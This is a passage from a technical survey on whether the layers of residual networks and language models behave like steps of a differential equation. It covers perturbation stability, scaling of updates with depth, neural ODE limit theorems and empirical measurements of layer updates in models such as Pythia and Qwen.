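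*Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (Chang, Meng and colleagues, 2017) introduced three networks of this type. They are reversible, so a computer can reconstruct earlier activations from later ones during training instead of storing them. *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies similar designs to language models, mainly to save memory.

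Like an exact flow, a reversible network never completely erases a perturbation, but it can amplify one. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that adds $\beta z$ to $y$ and then $\alpha y$ to $z$. This network is reversible for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but if both are 0.1, one kind of perturbation grows by 10.5% per layer, or about 22,000-fold over 100 layers, while another shrinks by the same factor. Rounding errors can then spoil the reconstruction of earlier activations. The network is stable if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have opposite signs and are small enough.

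Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, proved a more general result. For a broad class of Hamiltonian networks with the alternating update, the largest stretch factor of the propagator to the output is at least 1 at any depth and for any weights, so gradients can't vanish in every direction.

They also showed that perturbations can still grow without limit as depth increases. Their example is a two-dimensional equation with constant antisymmetric weights and a tanh. Every state travels around a closed loop, and larger loops take longer to complete. A state on a slightly larger loop gradually falls behind its neighbour until the two are on opposite sides, so the gap between them can become as wide as the loop, however small it was at first. The eigenvalues remain imaginary throughout. The example refuted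 an earlier conjecture that gradients would not explode if the weights were constant and the state changed slowly.

### What the experiments measured

Galimberti and colleagues tested most directly how perturbations behave. They trained a 32-layer Hamiltonian network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and computed the largest stretch factor from each layer to the output throughout training. These factors stayed between 1 and 11, and the network classified every test point correctly. An ordinary 32-layer network without residual connections did no better than chance, because its outputs became almost insensitive to all but the last few layers.

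The lower bound of 1 applies only to the direction that the network stretches most. In the Hamiltonian networks of this experiment, stretch factors come in pairs whose product is 1, so if one perturbation grows elevenfold, another must shrink to an eleventh of its length. An intervention in an arbitrary direction could therefore fade considerably, even in a network whose gradients are guaranteed not to vanish.

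Most other experiments measured accuracy, and they suggest that the constraints reduce it little, if at all. On handwritten digits, Haber and Ruthotto's 16-layer networks had validation errors of 1.38% with antisymmetric weights, 1.58% with the Hamiltonian design and 1.53% with no constraint. On CIFAR-10, the 218-layer Hamiltonian network of Chang and colleagues reached 94.02% accuracy, compared with 94.26% for a 110-layer ResNet with about as many parameters.

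The stable design did better at extreme depth. With 1,202 layers, the Hamiltonian network reached 93.84% accuracy, while Kaiming He and colleagues had obtained 92.07% from a ResNet of the same depth with twice as many parameters. It also clearly outperformed a ResNet when the researchers trained both on only a few percent of the images. They attributed this to stability, which is plausible, but the networks also differed in other ways.

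A cleaner comparison changes only the step size. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Robust ResNet* by multiplying every residual update by 0.1. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on AG-NEWS, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, usually with five random seeds per setting. Deep networks with the smaller step were more accurate and varied less between seeds. Without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, two of five 110-layer networks failed to train on CIFAR-10 at the usual step size of 1, and the smaller step made training much more reliable.

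The same researchers tested robustness by adding random noise to the training images and altering random characters in the training articles. Networks with a step of 0.1 did better at every noise level. The test data were clean, so this experiment measured how well a network learns from corrupted examples, not what happens to a perturbation added to a trained network. Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants*, derived bounds on how sensitive the features of two modified ResNets are to perturbations, and found that the modifications preserved accuracy.

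### Damping and information

A network that damps every perturbation also damps the differences between inputs that it has to tell apart. If the damping is uniform, noise and useful information shrink at the same rate. Over a total time of 10, damping at a rate of 0.05 leaves 61% of a difference, and damping at a rate of 0.5 leaves 0.7%.

Zhang and Wynter (2018), in *Smooth Inter-layer Propagation of Stabilized Neural Networks for Classification*, saw this in a task with two classes of points in a plane. They compared plain residual blocks with "shrinkage" blocks, whose derivative matrices have no positive eigenvalues:

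| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain blocks, step size 1 | 0.8 |
| Shrinkage blocks, step size 1 | below 0.7 |
| Shrinkage blocks, step size 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Plain blocks, step size 0.1 | 1.0 |

With plain blocks and unit steps, the activations grew to very large values and the classes stayed mixed. The shrinkage blocks stopped the growth but pulled the classes together, and going from 100 to 500 layers didn't help. But on a large, noisy set of Bitcoin transactions, shrinkage blocks were among the most accurate and most consistent. Some damping seems useful when much of the variation in the input is noise, as Haber and Ruthotto had suggested.

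Making the step size too small has a similar drawback, because a network whose updates are close to zero barely transforms its input. In a search over step sizes on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Han and colleagues found the best value near 0.1 for networks of 110 and 218 layers, and anywhere from 0.1 to 2 for a 20-layer network. A step of 0.001 made training very consistent but reduced accuracy.

### Growth and sensitivity exponents

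Transformers do not have antisymmetric weights, and in practice normalisation does much of the work of keeping them stable. Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, developed a way to compare such designs before training. They describe each residual update $f$ with two exponents:

$$\|f(h)\| \le c\,\|h\|^q + b, \qquad \|Df(h)\| \le \ell_1 R^{\sigma} + \ell_0 \quad\text{whenever } \|h\|\le R \text{ and } R \ge 1.$$

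The growth exponent $q$ limits how quickly updates can grow with the size of the state. If $q=0$, updates have a fixed maximum size. If $q=1$, they can grow in proportion to the state, which allows the state to grow exponentially with depth. If $q>1$, the bound on the state grows doubly exponentially, so within a few layers it can exceed the largest number the computer can represent. The sensitivity exponent $\sigma$ similarly limits how quickly the derivative of the update can grow with the state, and therefore how quickly small perturbations can grow.

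Attention without normalisation has $q=1$ and $\sigma=2$. Its output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the state, so it grows at most in proportion to the state. The weights are determined by scores, which are products of two other vectors computed from the state (the queries and keys), so a small change to the state changes the scores by an amount proportional to the state's size. The weights multiply vectors that are also proportional to the state, so doubling the state can quadruple the output's sensitivity to a small change. An MLP has $q=1$ and $\sigma=0$.

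Gu and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, using five random seeds for each:

| Version | $q$ | $\sigma$ of attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised input to every block | 0 | 0 | All five runs trained |
| No normalisation | 1 | 2 | All five runs diverged |
| Normalised input to queries and keys only | 1 | 1 | All five runs trained |

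In the version without normalisation, the attention scores rose sharply around training step 6,750, while the residual stream was still about as large as in the stable versions. The scores then kept growing much faster than the stream until training diverged. This order of events and the success of the third version suggest that attention sensitivity, more than growth of the state, was the main cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, because normalising the queries and keys also directly limits the size of the scores.

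State growth mattered more in other architectures. Without normalisation, the blocks of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, have $q=5$. In forecasting tasks, 39% of training runs blew up with three such blocks and 94% with eight. None did with blocks modified to have $q=1$.

The exponents can show which part of a design is risky, but not when the design will fail. The unnormalised GPT-2 had the same exponents at the first training step as at step 6,750. The weights changed between those steps, and they determine the constants $c$, $b$, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$.

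### From designed networks to ordinary ones

The designed networks show that constraints from the theory of differential equations can control perturbations without much loss of accuracy, but not that ordinary training finds weights with the same properties. Ordinary training evidently did not find similar weights in the comparison by Zhang, Han and colleagues, where the weights of one early layer in a 218-layer ResNet averaged 51 and 106 in two runs with the usual step size, but about 4 with a step of 0.1.

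Normalising the input to every block, as most language models do, gives a transformer $q=0$ and $\sigma=0$. This guarantee is much weaker than the one the antisymmetric design is meant to provide. It prevents a block's sensitivity from increasing without limit as the stream grows, but it still allows a network to damp a perturbation strongly or to multiply it by 1.3 at every layer, which amounts to more than 500-fold growth over 24 layers. Whether an edit to a trained language model grows or fades therefore depends on the actual layer Jacobians, which researchers have to measure.

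## When a deeper residual network approaches a differential equation

To test whether layers approximate a flow, mathematicians make residual networks deeper and check whether their states converge to the solution of a differential equation. Convergence depends on how fast the updates shrink as depth increases and on how the weights vary from one layer to the next, both of which training can change.

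### The distance between a network and its equation

Sander and colleagues put a factor of $1/L$ in front of every update of an $L$-layer network, so that the total time is 1:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac1L f_l(h_l).$$

They compare it with an equation $dh/ds=\varphi(h,s)$, where $\varphi$ varies smoothly with depth $s$ and equals $f_l$ at $s=l/L$. At every layer, the distance between the two is at most

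$$\Big\|h_l - h\big(\tfrac lL\big)\Big\| \le \frac{e^K-1}{2K}\cdot\frac{C}{L}.$$

Here $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$ with respect to $h$, and $C$ is the largest size of the state's acceleration, $\partial\varphi/\partial s+(\partial\varphi/\partial h)\,\varphi$, in a region that contains the path. An Euler step leaves out this acceleration. With $K=C=1$, the bound is 0.036 for 24 layers and half that for 48.

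The bound may not shrink with depth, because $C$ can grow. $\varphi$ moves from $f_l$ to $f_{l+1}$ over a depth of $1/L$, so it changes at a rate of $L(f_{l+1}-f_l)$. If neighbouring functions differ by a fixed amount, this rate grows in proportion to $L$ and cancels the $1/L$ in the bound. With interpolated weights, the earlier example of weights that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ leaves a gap of 2/3 at any depth. A gap can also remain when the functions are interpolated. If $f_l$ is the constant $l$, the network adds $(L-1)/2$ and the equation adds $L/2$, so their results differ by 1/2 for every $L$.

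Both gaps disappear if the comparison equation uses each layer's function for an interval of $1/L$ and then switches abruptly to the next. In the two examples, this equation reproduces the network exactly. More generally, if the updates and their derivatives stay bounded, each interval contributes an error of order $1/L^2$, so the total error over all $L$ intervals is of order $1/L$. Almost any residual network with small steps is therefore close to some equation of this kind. This is a weak result, because the equation contains a separate piece for every layer.

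A theorem by Huan and Yuan separates this kind of closeness from convergence to a single flow, which is what transferring an intervention between models of different depths would require. Let $\theta^{(L)}(t)$ be the weights of the $L$-layer network, held constant within each layer, and let $\theta(t)$ be a fixed curve of weights. The distance between the network's states and the flow that $\theta$ defines is at most

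$$C_T\Big(\Delta t + \int_0^T \|\theta^{(L)}(t)-\theta(t)\|\,dt\Big),$$

where the constant $C_T$ does not depend on the number of layers. If no fixed curve exists, only the first term remains, and it measures the distance to an equation that may change with every new depth. The integral tolerates isolated exceptions, since one odd layer out of $L$ adds only about $1/L$ to it. Weights that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, however, stay at an average distance of at least 1 from any fixed curve.

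### Changing the solver

If a trained neural ODE follows a flow, replacing its numerical solver with a more accurate one should leave its predictions unchanged. *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020) tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and two synthetic tasks. One of the synthetic tasks was to predict which of three valleys a sliding particle would come to rest in.

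A model trained on this task with steps of 1/256 had smooth paths that did not cross, but with steps of 1/8 the paths crossed. In general, models trained with overly coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when the researchers switched to a finer solver. Training had fitted the function to the errors of one particular solver, so the model worked only with that solver. Each dataset had a critical step size below which switching to a finer solver made no clear difference.

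When models were tested with the solver used in training, their accuracy did not clearly depend on step size. Good performance is therefore not evidence that a model follows the flow of a differential equation. An ordinary residual network resembles a model trained with large steps, because nothing in its training penalises dependence on its fixed step size.

Some residual networks do pass a version of the test. Sander and colleagues trained image networks in which all blocks within a stage shared the same weights, with each update multiplied by $1/L$, so adding more copies of a block amounts to taking smaller steps. When they moved the weights to deeper networks without retraining, accuracy stayed above 94.5% on CIFAR-10 (95.25% before) and above 72% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs (73.1% before).

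They also tried to run networks backwards, estimating each state from the next one as $h_l \approx h_{l+1}-f_l(h_{l+1})/L$. The error shrinks like $1/L$ if the updates and their derivatives stay bounded, whether or not neighbouring layers are alike. Training a standard 101-layer ResNet from scratch on ImageNet failed when they used this method on a stage of 23 blocks. Evidently 23 ordinary blocks, roughly the depth of a small language model, were too few even for a continuous approximation that needs only small steps.

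### Whether training keeps neighbouring layers alike

Gradient descent has some tendency to keep weights varying smoothly with depth. The gradient for a layer's weights depends on the layer's input and on the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If both change little from one layer to the next, and the weights are already similar, neighbouring layers receive similar updates and remain similar.

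Sander and colleagues proved that, for linear residual functions $f_l(h)=\theta_l h$, the difference between the weights of neighbouring layers stays of order $1/L$ however long training lasts, provided that it starts at that order and that the initial loss and weights are sufficiently small. If the initial weights also approach a fixed curve at rate $1/L$ as the depth $L$ grows, so do the trained weights, and the networks converge to one differential equation.

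Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, extended the result to nonlinear networks. They assume a factor of $1/L$ in front of each update, a smooth activation function, and initial weights that vary smoothly with depth, for example because all layers start with the same weights. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero, with large gradients clipped. Under these conditions, after any fixed training time $T$, the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most a constant divided by $L$. The constant in the proof grows exponentially with $T$, although the differences grew much more slowly in experiments.

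The proof needs further assumptions to cover unlimited training time. The hidden layers must be wider than a constant times the number of training examples, and the target values must be small enough. Under these conditions, the loss goes to zero and the trained weights still approach a smooth function of depth. A language model trained on trillions of tokens can't meet the width condition.

Marion and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, starting either with the same weights in every layer or with independent random weights. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

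| Activation | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | Same in every layer | 59.8% | Yes |
| None (linear) | Independent | 59.6% | No |
| GELU | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Training did not make the weights smooth unless they started that way, and with ReLU it removed even that initial smoothness. With GELU, the smooth network was almost six points less accurate. Since people usually start from independent random weights, these results are a reason to doubt that ordinary networks have smooth weights. However, the researchers judged smoothness from plots of individual weights and did not compare the layers' functions.

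### How trained weights scale with depth

In these theorems, the factor $1/L$ is part of the design. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, instead let training choose the size of the updates. They trained networks of many depths, up to 10,321 layers, with layers of the form

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+\delta_l\,\sigma(A_l h_l+b_l),$$

and measured how the multiplier $\delta$ and the weights $A$ changed with $L$. The usual neural ODE limit needs $\delta$ to shrink like $1/L$ while $A$ approaches a smooth function of depth without shrinking. None of their networks behaved this way.

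With tanh as the activation and one multiplier shared by all layers, $\delta$ shrank like $L^{-0.7}$, and $A$ like $L^{-0.2}$ on handwritten digits and $L^{-0.3}$ on synthetic data. After rescaling, the weights varied smoothly with depth, although nothing in the training objective rewarded this. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the two exponents add up to 1 and both are positive, the states converge to the solution of

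$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\bar A(t)\,h+\bar b(t).$$

The activation function has dropped out. Its inputs shrink as depth increases, and tanh is nearly a straight line close to zero.

In this limit, the effect of an intervention of any strength would satisfy the variational equation exactly, because the difference between two solutions of a linear equation solves the same equation without $\bar b$. Doubling a steering vector would always double its effect. Real models are far from this limit. With an exponent of 0.3, the weights shrink by a factor of 16 at 10,321 layers but only 2.6 at 24.

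The ReLU networks had a separate multiplier in each layer, and their weights consisted of a smooth trend plus a part that fluctuated like random noise from layer to layer. Removing the fluctuating part raised the training loss about tenfold, so that part must have contained something the network had learned. The theorem for smooth activations says that weights of this kind lead to a stochastic differential equation, in which the state follows a steady trend but also receives random pushes. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks.

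Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 8 to 121 residual blocks, approached neither an ordinary nor a stochastic differential equation. Their largest weights barely shrank as the networks got deeper, and the pattern suggested that a few large weights remain at any depth. In such a network, moving an activation edit past one important layer could abruptly change its effect. The follow-up *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) also found that the limit can be an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one or neither.

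### Updates of size $1/L$ and $1/\sqrt L$

A one-dimensional network shows why the scaling matters so much. Suppose that layer $n$ multiplies a perturbation by $1+x_n/\sqrt L$, where the $x_n$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. After $L$ layers, the perturbation has grown by the factor

$$P_L=\prod_{n=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac{x_n}{\sqrt L}\Big), \qquad \ln P_L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} x_n-\frac{1}{2L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} x_n^2.$$

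As $L$ increases, the first sum divided by $\sqrt L$ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last term approaches $-1/2$. The median factor therefore approaches $e^{-1/2}\approx 0.61$. The mean of $P_L$ is higher, at exactly 1, because a few networks amplify strongly. These networks also raise the mean square, which is $(1+1/L)^L$ and tends to $e\approx 2.72$.

With updates of size $1/L$, the mean square is $(1+1/L^2)^L$. Both the mean square and the product itself tend to 1 as $L$ grows, because the random contributions cancel. At 24 layers the cancellation is incomplete, and the product still typically differs from 1 by about 0.2.

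Under $1/\sqrt L$ scaling, the average effect is a poor predictor of what a single intervention will do. In the one-dimensional example, about 31% of very deep networks amplify the perturbation and the rest shrink it. 5% of the networks shrink it to less than 0.12 times its original size, and 5% amplify it to more than 3.1 times its original size.

As the number of dimensions grows, the final length of a perturbation becomes more predictable, but its direction does not. Suppose that each layer multiplies the perturbation by $I+W_n/\sqrt L$, where $W_n$ is a $d\times d$ matrix of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. If $d$ is large, the random stretches average out, and the length grows by a factor close to $\sqrt e\approx 1.65$ in nearly every network. With $d=1{,}000$, this factor varies by only about 3%. The component along the original direction keeps roughly its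 initial length, and the layers add a component about 1.3 times as long in a random direction, so the perturbation turns by about 53 degrees. The statistics of the weights are therefore enough to predict how much a steering vector grows, but not which outputs the new component affects. If the weights themselves are known, the layer Jacobians give both for that particular network.

*Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) proves the corresponding limits for untrained networks. Independent weights with a factor of $1/\sqrt L$ lead to a stochastic differential equation, while smoothly varying weights with a factor of $1/L$ lead to an ordinary one. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) derives the stochastic limit for a simplified transformer that has attention but no MLPs, with random matrices applied to the output of attention. All tokens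 pass through the same random matrices, so their updates are related, as are those of edited and unedited runs. Normalisation places each token on a sphere, where two tokens eventually either merge or move to opposite points, and an average over networks could not describe either outcome. Which outcomes are possible depends on the dimension and on how sharply attention concentrates.

The scaling also affects what a network can learn. Chizat (*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, 2025) explains that under $1/\sqrt L$ scaling, the random initial weights amplify small weight changes so much that each block responds almost linearly to training. With smaller residual updates, the blocks keep their full nonlinear dependence on the weights. Chizat cites experiments by Dey and colleagues in which transformers with $1/L$ scaling did very well at language modelling. Adding the $1/L$ factor needn't hurt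 image networks. In tests by Sander and colleagues, a 101-layer ResNet reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with or without it, and on ImageNet it reached 77.9% with the factor and 77.8% without.

### A flow without smooth weights

Marion and colleagues expected that independent initial weights would lead to a stochastic equation, as earlier work had suggested. Chizat proved that with updates of size $1/L$ they lead to an ordinary one, even though neighbouring layers start with unrelated weights. The reason is the cancellation in the product above. Over a short stretch of depth, the state barely moves while it passes through many layers, so only their average effect matters. In the limit, the state follows

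$$\frac{dh}{ds}=\mathbb E\big[\phi(h,z(s))\big],$$

where $\phi(h,z)$ is the contribution of one unit, such as a neuron or an attention head, with weights $z$, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over the distribution of weights at depth $s$. Chizat calls this a neural mean ODE. With $M$ units per layer and a fixed dimension of the residual stream, the error after a fixed number of training steps is of order $1/L+1/\sqrt{LM}$. Depth and width both help with the averaging, so even one unit per layer is enough if there are enough layers.

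Smoothness across depth is therefore sufficient for a flow but not necessary, because only the average over many layers has to vary smoothly. This weakens the prediction about moving an intervention by one layer. The effect should still change only slightly, but the small changes from one layer to the next can be irregular.

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let the dimension $D$ of the residual stream grow as well, and obtained an error of order

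$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}}+\frac1{\sqrt D}.$$

They point out that the Llama 3 language models have the right proportions, with MLPs three to four times as wide as the residual stream. For 32 layers and a ratio of 3.5, the middle term is about 0.09. But the constants in front of these terms grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so the formula gives no useful bound for a fully trained model.

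*Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) gives a simpler description of the limit, in which training a very large network from random weights amounts to ordinary gradient descent on a mean ODE whose initial weights have a Gaussian distribution. With the initial input and output embeddings fixed, the states are deterministic in the limit. Two networks with the same initial embeddings and training data but different random blocks should therefore respond to an intervention in nearly the same way, unlike under $1/\sqrt L$ scaling.

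The closest of these theorems to the training of language models is by Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*. AdamW is the optimiser that most language model developers use. At each step it pulls all weights slightly towards zero, and Gibson and Reisinger show that this keeps them within a fixed bounded set throughout training. For a transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ attention heads per layer, the error is of order

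$$\frac1L+\frac{1}{L^{1/3}\sqrt H}.$$

Making the model eight times as deep only halves the second term. The bound holds for all inputs up to a given size, including ones not in the training data, and doesn't get worse with longer prompts.

The theorem covers the backward vectors as well as the states. These vectors give the first-order effect of an edit on the loss, so a small edit at a given relative depth should have nearly the same effect in all sufficiently deep models of this kind. This is the strongest theoretical support so far for transferring interventions between models of different depths. The theorem applies only to models trained for a fixed number of steps, with a factor of $1/(LH)$ in front of each update and no MLPs, normalisation or causal mask. Standard language models have all three components and usually lack the factor, so researchers have to measure whether the states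 in these models follow a smooth path through the layers.

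## Whether the layers of language models follow a smooth path

Liu and colleagues approached this question by asking what a language model gains from extra layers. They compared three hypotheses:

- **Composition of distinct stages.** Early layers handle simple features such as syntax, and later layers build more abstract ones from them. Easy tokens should stop changing early, and a deeper model should repeat the first stages of a shallower one and add new stages on top.
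- **Smooth dynamics.** The layers are Euler steps along one path, so a deeper model takes smaller steps along it.
- **Averaging over similar layers.** Each layer makes a noisy attempt at the same overall transformation, scaled down by the number of layers, and the errors partly cancel when the updates add up. Updates should again shrink with depth, but neighbouring ones can look quite different because their errors differ.

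### Updates in the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open language models that share one architecture and come in many sizes. The researchers ran about two million tokens of web text through several of them and measured the angle between each token's vector before and after every layer.

In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the vector by almost 90 degrees, while most of the middle layers each turned it by around 26 degrees. About 99.6% of tokens followed this pattern. The other 0.4% hardly changed in the middle layers, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of their documents, not especially easy words.

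In Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers in the model, while the angles in the first and last layers stayed large. The Qwen2.5 and OPT families showed much the same pattern, although in OPT several of the last layers seemed to differ from the middle ones.

These results are evidence against a strict form of composition, in which every added layer does a new job, but they are compatible with a few broad stages that each span many layers. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports three such stages in the similarity between neighbouring layers' states, with consistent boundaries across three architectures.

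The updates in the middle layers are small only compared with those at the ends. To turn a vector by 26 degrees, a layer has to add an update at least 43% as long as the vector.

Liu and colleagues measured the angle between successive updates to distinguish smooth dynamics from averaging. On a smooth path sampled finely enough, successive updates point in nearly the same direction. In the Pythia models the angles were large, so successive updates were only weakly correlated.

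### Why small updates are not enough

Suppose each of $L$ layers moves the state a distance of $1/L$, with odd layers moving it north-east and even layers south-east. As $L$ grows, the state's path approaches a straight line running east. The updates shrink, as a differential equation requires, but successive updates stay at right angles at any depth, so neighbouring layers never become similar.

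Independent random updates of size $1/\sqrt L$ also shrink with depth, but they lead to the stochastic limit instead of a smooth path.

The Pythia measurements favour updates of size $1/L$ over $1/\sqrt L$. Going from 6 to 36 layers should shrink updates sixfold under $1/L$ scaling, but only about 2.4-fold under $1/\sqrt L$. However, $1/L$ scaling doesn't establish depth smoothness, because the zigzag example has the same scaling and isn't smooth in depth.

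### How the loss falls with depth

The hypotheses also differ in how quickly extra layers should reduce the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} = L_0 + A\,m^{-\alpha} + B\,\ell^{-\beta} + C\,D^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $m$ is the width of the residual stream, $\ell$ the number of layers, $D$ the amount of training data and $L_0$ the loss that no model can avoid. The researchers fitted the constants to results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained to study the effects of model and data size. They dropped the 40 points with the highest losses, mostly from early in training, which left 203. The fitted depth exponent $\beta$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the depth roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. Excluding the unusual first and last layers from the count gave 1.1 ± 0.2.

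The formula fits well, with an average error of 0.4%, but the effects of depth and width are hard to separate because the deeper models are also wider, with depth growing roughly as $m^{0.67}$. Along that trend, the fitted depth term falls as $m^{-0.80}$ and the width term as $m^{-0.98}$, so the fit can easily mistake the effect of one for the other. Refitting 200 random resamples of the data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02. This spread is much narrower than the original standard error, which makes the real uncertainty hard to judge.

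### The teacher-student test

To find out which exponent each hypothesis predicts, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks (the students) to copy the outputs of a random 128-layer network (the teacher). The students had 6 to 48 layers. All the networks had MLPs and normalisation but no attention, and their residual streams were 32 numbers wide.

In some experiments, every layer of the teacher had the same weights, so its states followed a smooth path. In others, each layer had independent weights, and the states moved more like a random walk.

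For a smooth teacher, a well-trained student's main error comes from taking finite steps. Each step contributes an error of order $1/\ell^2$. If the errors of different layers are independent, they add up to a total of order $\sqrt\ell/\ell^2=\ell^{-3/2}$. The loss near its minimum grows with the square of this total, so it falls as $1/\ell^3$. If the errors all point the same way, the total is of order $1/\ell$ and the loss falls only as $1/\ell^2$.

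Averaging reduces the loss more slowly. Each layer contributes an error of order $1/\ell$, independent errors add up to a total of order $1/\sqrt\ell$, and the loss falls as $1/\ell$.

The researchers also tried student models that imitate a midpoint method, which first estimates the state halfway through a step and then uses the rate of change there. This should help if the teacher's layers follow a smooth path and make no difference otherwise.

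| Teacher's layers | Student | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Ordinary, early in training | 1 | About 1 |
| Same weights | Ordinary, after convergence | 3 | Near 3 |
| Same weights | Midpoint | 5 | About 4 |
| Independent weights | Ordinary | 1 | About 1 |
| Independent weights | Midpoint | 1 | About 1 |

Students of the independent-weight teachers also resembled language models internally. Their layers made updates of similar size, which shrank in inverse proportion to the network's depth, and successive updates were nearly at right angles. Liu and colleagues concluded that averaging probably explains the depth scaling of language models, but said they couldn't rule out other mechanisms.

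### How far the inference holds

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that language models have converged. A student that is still learning a smooth path also has a depth exponent of about 1, because the remaining training errors are larger than the errors from approximating the path in finite steps. This stage lasted especially long when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs, as language models often do. In those experiments, the loss was still falling after 80,000 training steps. The formula for the Chinchilla models has separate terms for depth and data but none for their interaction, so it can't show whether more training would raise the depth exponent.

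The correlation test is also less decisive than it looks, because a network can learn from a smooth teacher without having smooth-looking updates itself. Students of smooth teachers had more closely aligned updates than other students, but the angles between their updates were still far from zero. Liu and colleagues suggest limited training or symmetries in the network as possible reasons.

The toy model has no attention, so it processes each input separately. The researchers argue that interactions between tokens shouldn't affect how the loss scales with depth, but their experiments don't test this. Attention lets one layer fetch information that a later layer needs, so the order of the layers can matter. Two successive updates may also point in unrelated directions because the layers read different tokens and perform different computations. In that case, weak correlation between updates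 would be a sign that the layers combine small, distinct steps rather than repeat the same computation with noise.

Finally, averaging and flow can occur together. If all updates in the 22 middle layers of Pythia-410M had the same length, and any two of them were 84 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.1), the direction they share would account for only 10% of the squared length of a single update. Over 22 layers, however, the shared parts add up while the unrelated parts mostly cancel, so the shared direction would account for 71% of the squared length of the total movement.

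The updates probably share some direction, given how they shrink as models get deeper. If their sizes fell as $1/\ell$ and their directions were unrelated, the total movement would fall as $1/\sqrt\ell$, and a model four times as deep would move its states half as far. It would be strange for deeper models to change their inputs so much less.

Chizat's theorem shows that a network whose layers share an average update in this way can approach a differential equation even if neighbouring layers never become alike. The error formula of Chaintron, Chizat and Maass even gives the right exponents if the MLPs' width is a fixed multiple of the stream's and the loss grows with the square of the error. The largest depth term then falls as $1/\ell$ and the width term as $1/m$. This agreement is only suggestive, because the formula is an upper bound. The measurements are therefore fairly good evidence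 against depth smoothness, but much weaker evidence against a flow that emerges from averaging.

### Near-linear maps between layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected token vectors before and after each layer and fitted the matrix that best predicts the second set from the first. In the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models they tested, the matrix accounted for about 99% of the variation.

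Most of this comes from the residual connection. If a layer adds an unpredictable vector a tenth as long as its input, copying the input still explains 99% of the variation in the output. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the input and tried to predict only what the layer added, the fit was considerably worse.

They also trained small language models with a penalty that pushed neighbouring layers' states to point in the same direction. The states became more alike but the updates became less linear, so similar states are a poor guide to how simple the updates are. The models scored somewhat better on language tests.

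Fitting a separate matrix to each layer is a weak test of smoothness across depth, because neighbouring matrices could be completely different. Kayal and Dashti (2026) ran a stricter test in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitting a single matrix to all layers at once for each of 57 exam subjects. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, the fit explained about 99% of the variation across most of the middle layers, but 73% at the last layer and none at the first.

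The average error was about 18% of the state's length. In a direct comparison on five of the subjects, the matrix had an error of 19.0%, while predicting no change gave 24.5%. The shared matrix thus captures something about the updates, but most of its apparent accuracy comes from states changing slowly. Kayal and Dashti also report that a nonlinear method had an error of at least 64%. That is far worse than predicting no change, so it probably reflects a poor choice of method more than any linearity in the layers.

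A simple map that explains 99% of the variation may still miss much of what determines the next token. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) approximated layers with maps that act on each token separately and are fitted to nearby states. These maps reproduced the direction of the full update almost perfectly. When Yoo replaced the real layer with the approximation, the tokens with larger errors also had larger changes in the model's predictions. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2, another small language model. Some correlation is unsurprising, since a larger error is a larger perturbation.

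### Changing the solver in a language model

Researchers can also swap the solver in a language model, as Ott and colleagues did with neural ODEs. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on existing models without retraining them. In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, they replaced the single pass through four middle layers with two half-sized steps, each using all four layers as one update function. Average accuracy on 16 tasks rose slightly, from 55.6% to 56.1%.

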